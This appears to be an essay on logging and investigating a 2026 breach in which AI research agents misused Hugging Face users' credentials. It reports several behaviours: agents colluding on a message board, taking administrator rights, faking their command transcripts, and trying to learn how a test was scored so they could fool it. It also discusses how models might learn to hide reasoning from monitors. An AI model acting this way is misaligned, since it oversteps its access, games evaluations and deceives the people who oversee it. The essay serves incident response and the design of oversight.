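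Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but couldn't tell which model had caused them. The agents had used Hugging Face users' credentials, so the accounts in the company's logs would have identified the wrong people.

OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection by comparing records, since neither company's log would have been enough alone. On July 20 OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and in its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

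METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, relied on a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript contained one agent's commands, their results and its written reasoning. From these records the investigators established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

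They also checked whether the records were complete by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the command that had written each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest had disappeared when the agents' working environments reset.

Other gaps made the work harder:

- The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no time for each action. The investigators had to estimate these, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
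- Many agents had used one shared credential for the software store, so the credential could not distinguish them. They also chose their own names on the board. The investigators at first took one agent's name for a phase of a project.
- Agents had gained administrator rights over the system holding the board by July 19, and OpenAI copied the board on July 20. The investigators found no successful deletions but could not rule them out.

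More seriously, some of the records were false. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, agents had made the transcript display one command while another ran. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's description of its transcripts as the real ones, unless OpenAI and METR are referring to different logs.

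An agent's transcript shouldn't be the only record of what it did. The machine that runs a command should write its own entry somewhere the agent can't reach. The recorder designed by Bindschaedler and colleagues has separate fields for the action an agent proposed and the command that ran. A mismatch between them would reveal a false entry, provided the agent can't influence both fields.

Reading the records cost far more than keeping them. The investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript, and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, including missing a large amount of data for one chart. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it.

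### Changes at OpenAI

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research jobs on July 5 and 6. After the breach, it began setting up a common baseline for monitoring identity and permissions, network traffic and control-plane activity across its research systems. It is also adding sensors on individual machines to detect agents gaining extra rights, and automated tests to check whether its controls still work.

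OpenAI's other main change is to have AI systems check agents' reasoning and commands during training and testing as well as in everyday coding. It wants this monitoring to cover every job in which a model can use tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. The staff paged are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

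OpenAI claims that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it knowing what to look for. Staff had also received an accurate alert in June and let the test continue, so the new rule on pausing may matter more than the extra monitoring. OpenAI is also building a tool that stops tests by agent type or task, which will work only if each run is labeled correctly.

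### Should the log include an agent's reasoning?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. Investigators of the Hugging Face breach found this text valuable because the agents' actions fitted more than one goal, and a list of downloaded files probably could not have shown which was right. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for the test's solutions, but METR concluded from the agents' reasoning and messages that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system.

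The reasoning was also useful for investigating events that nobody had thought suspicious at the time. When OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from earlier training runs, it found that cheating had increased as training went on. In at least one falsified transcript, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the deception had worked, so the reasoning was more accurate than the record of commands.

Bindschaedler and colleagues nevertheless leave reasoning out of their recorder. They argue that its form varies between providers and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that some providers may not let customers log it. The last objection is weaker for a company running its own models. But reasoning, like session recordings, can contain passwords and private data, and it can also reveal how a company trains its models. OpenAI let METR publish only 30 verbatim excerpts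 of reasoning.

A model's written reasoning may also not reflect what drives its behavior. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often used hints placed in its questions, but mentioned them in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may behave differently. An agent can also be sincere but wrong. The one that started the main message board in July mistakenly believed that the others had discovered messaging independently.

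Agents may not always reveal their intentions in their reasoning as openly as they did in July. Many intended to falsify the record of their commands, but they did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning. If a company starts penalising models for what they write there, they may learn to leave out the incriminating parts.

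An agent's reasoning is good evidence when the agent admits to something in it, but the lack of an admission is only weak evidence of innocence. A company should keep the reasoning of every agent with administrative rights, but shouldn't let it replace any of the fields in the main log. Storage space isn't an obstacle, since 1,300 transcripts would take up about 26 gigabytes, assuming 5 million tokens each.

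The main entry can hold a hash of the reasoning, while the text goes into a separate encrypted store with fewer readers and a shorter retention period. Thirty days, the period suggested earlier for session recordings, would be too short, because the agents first used their message board in May and OpenAI began investigating the breach in late July.
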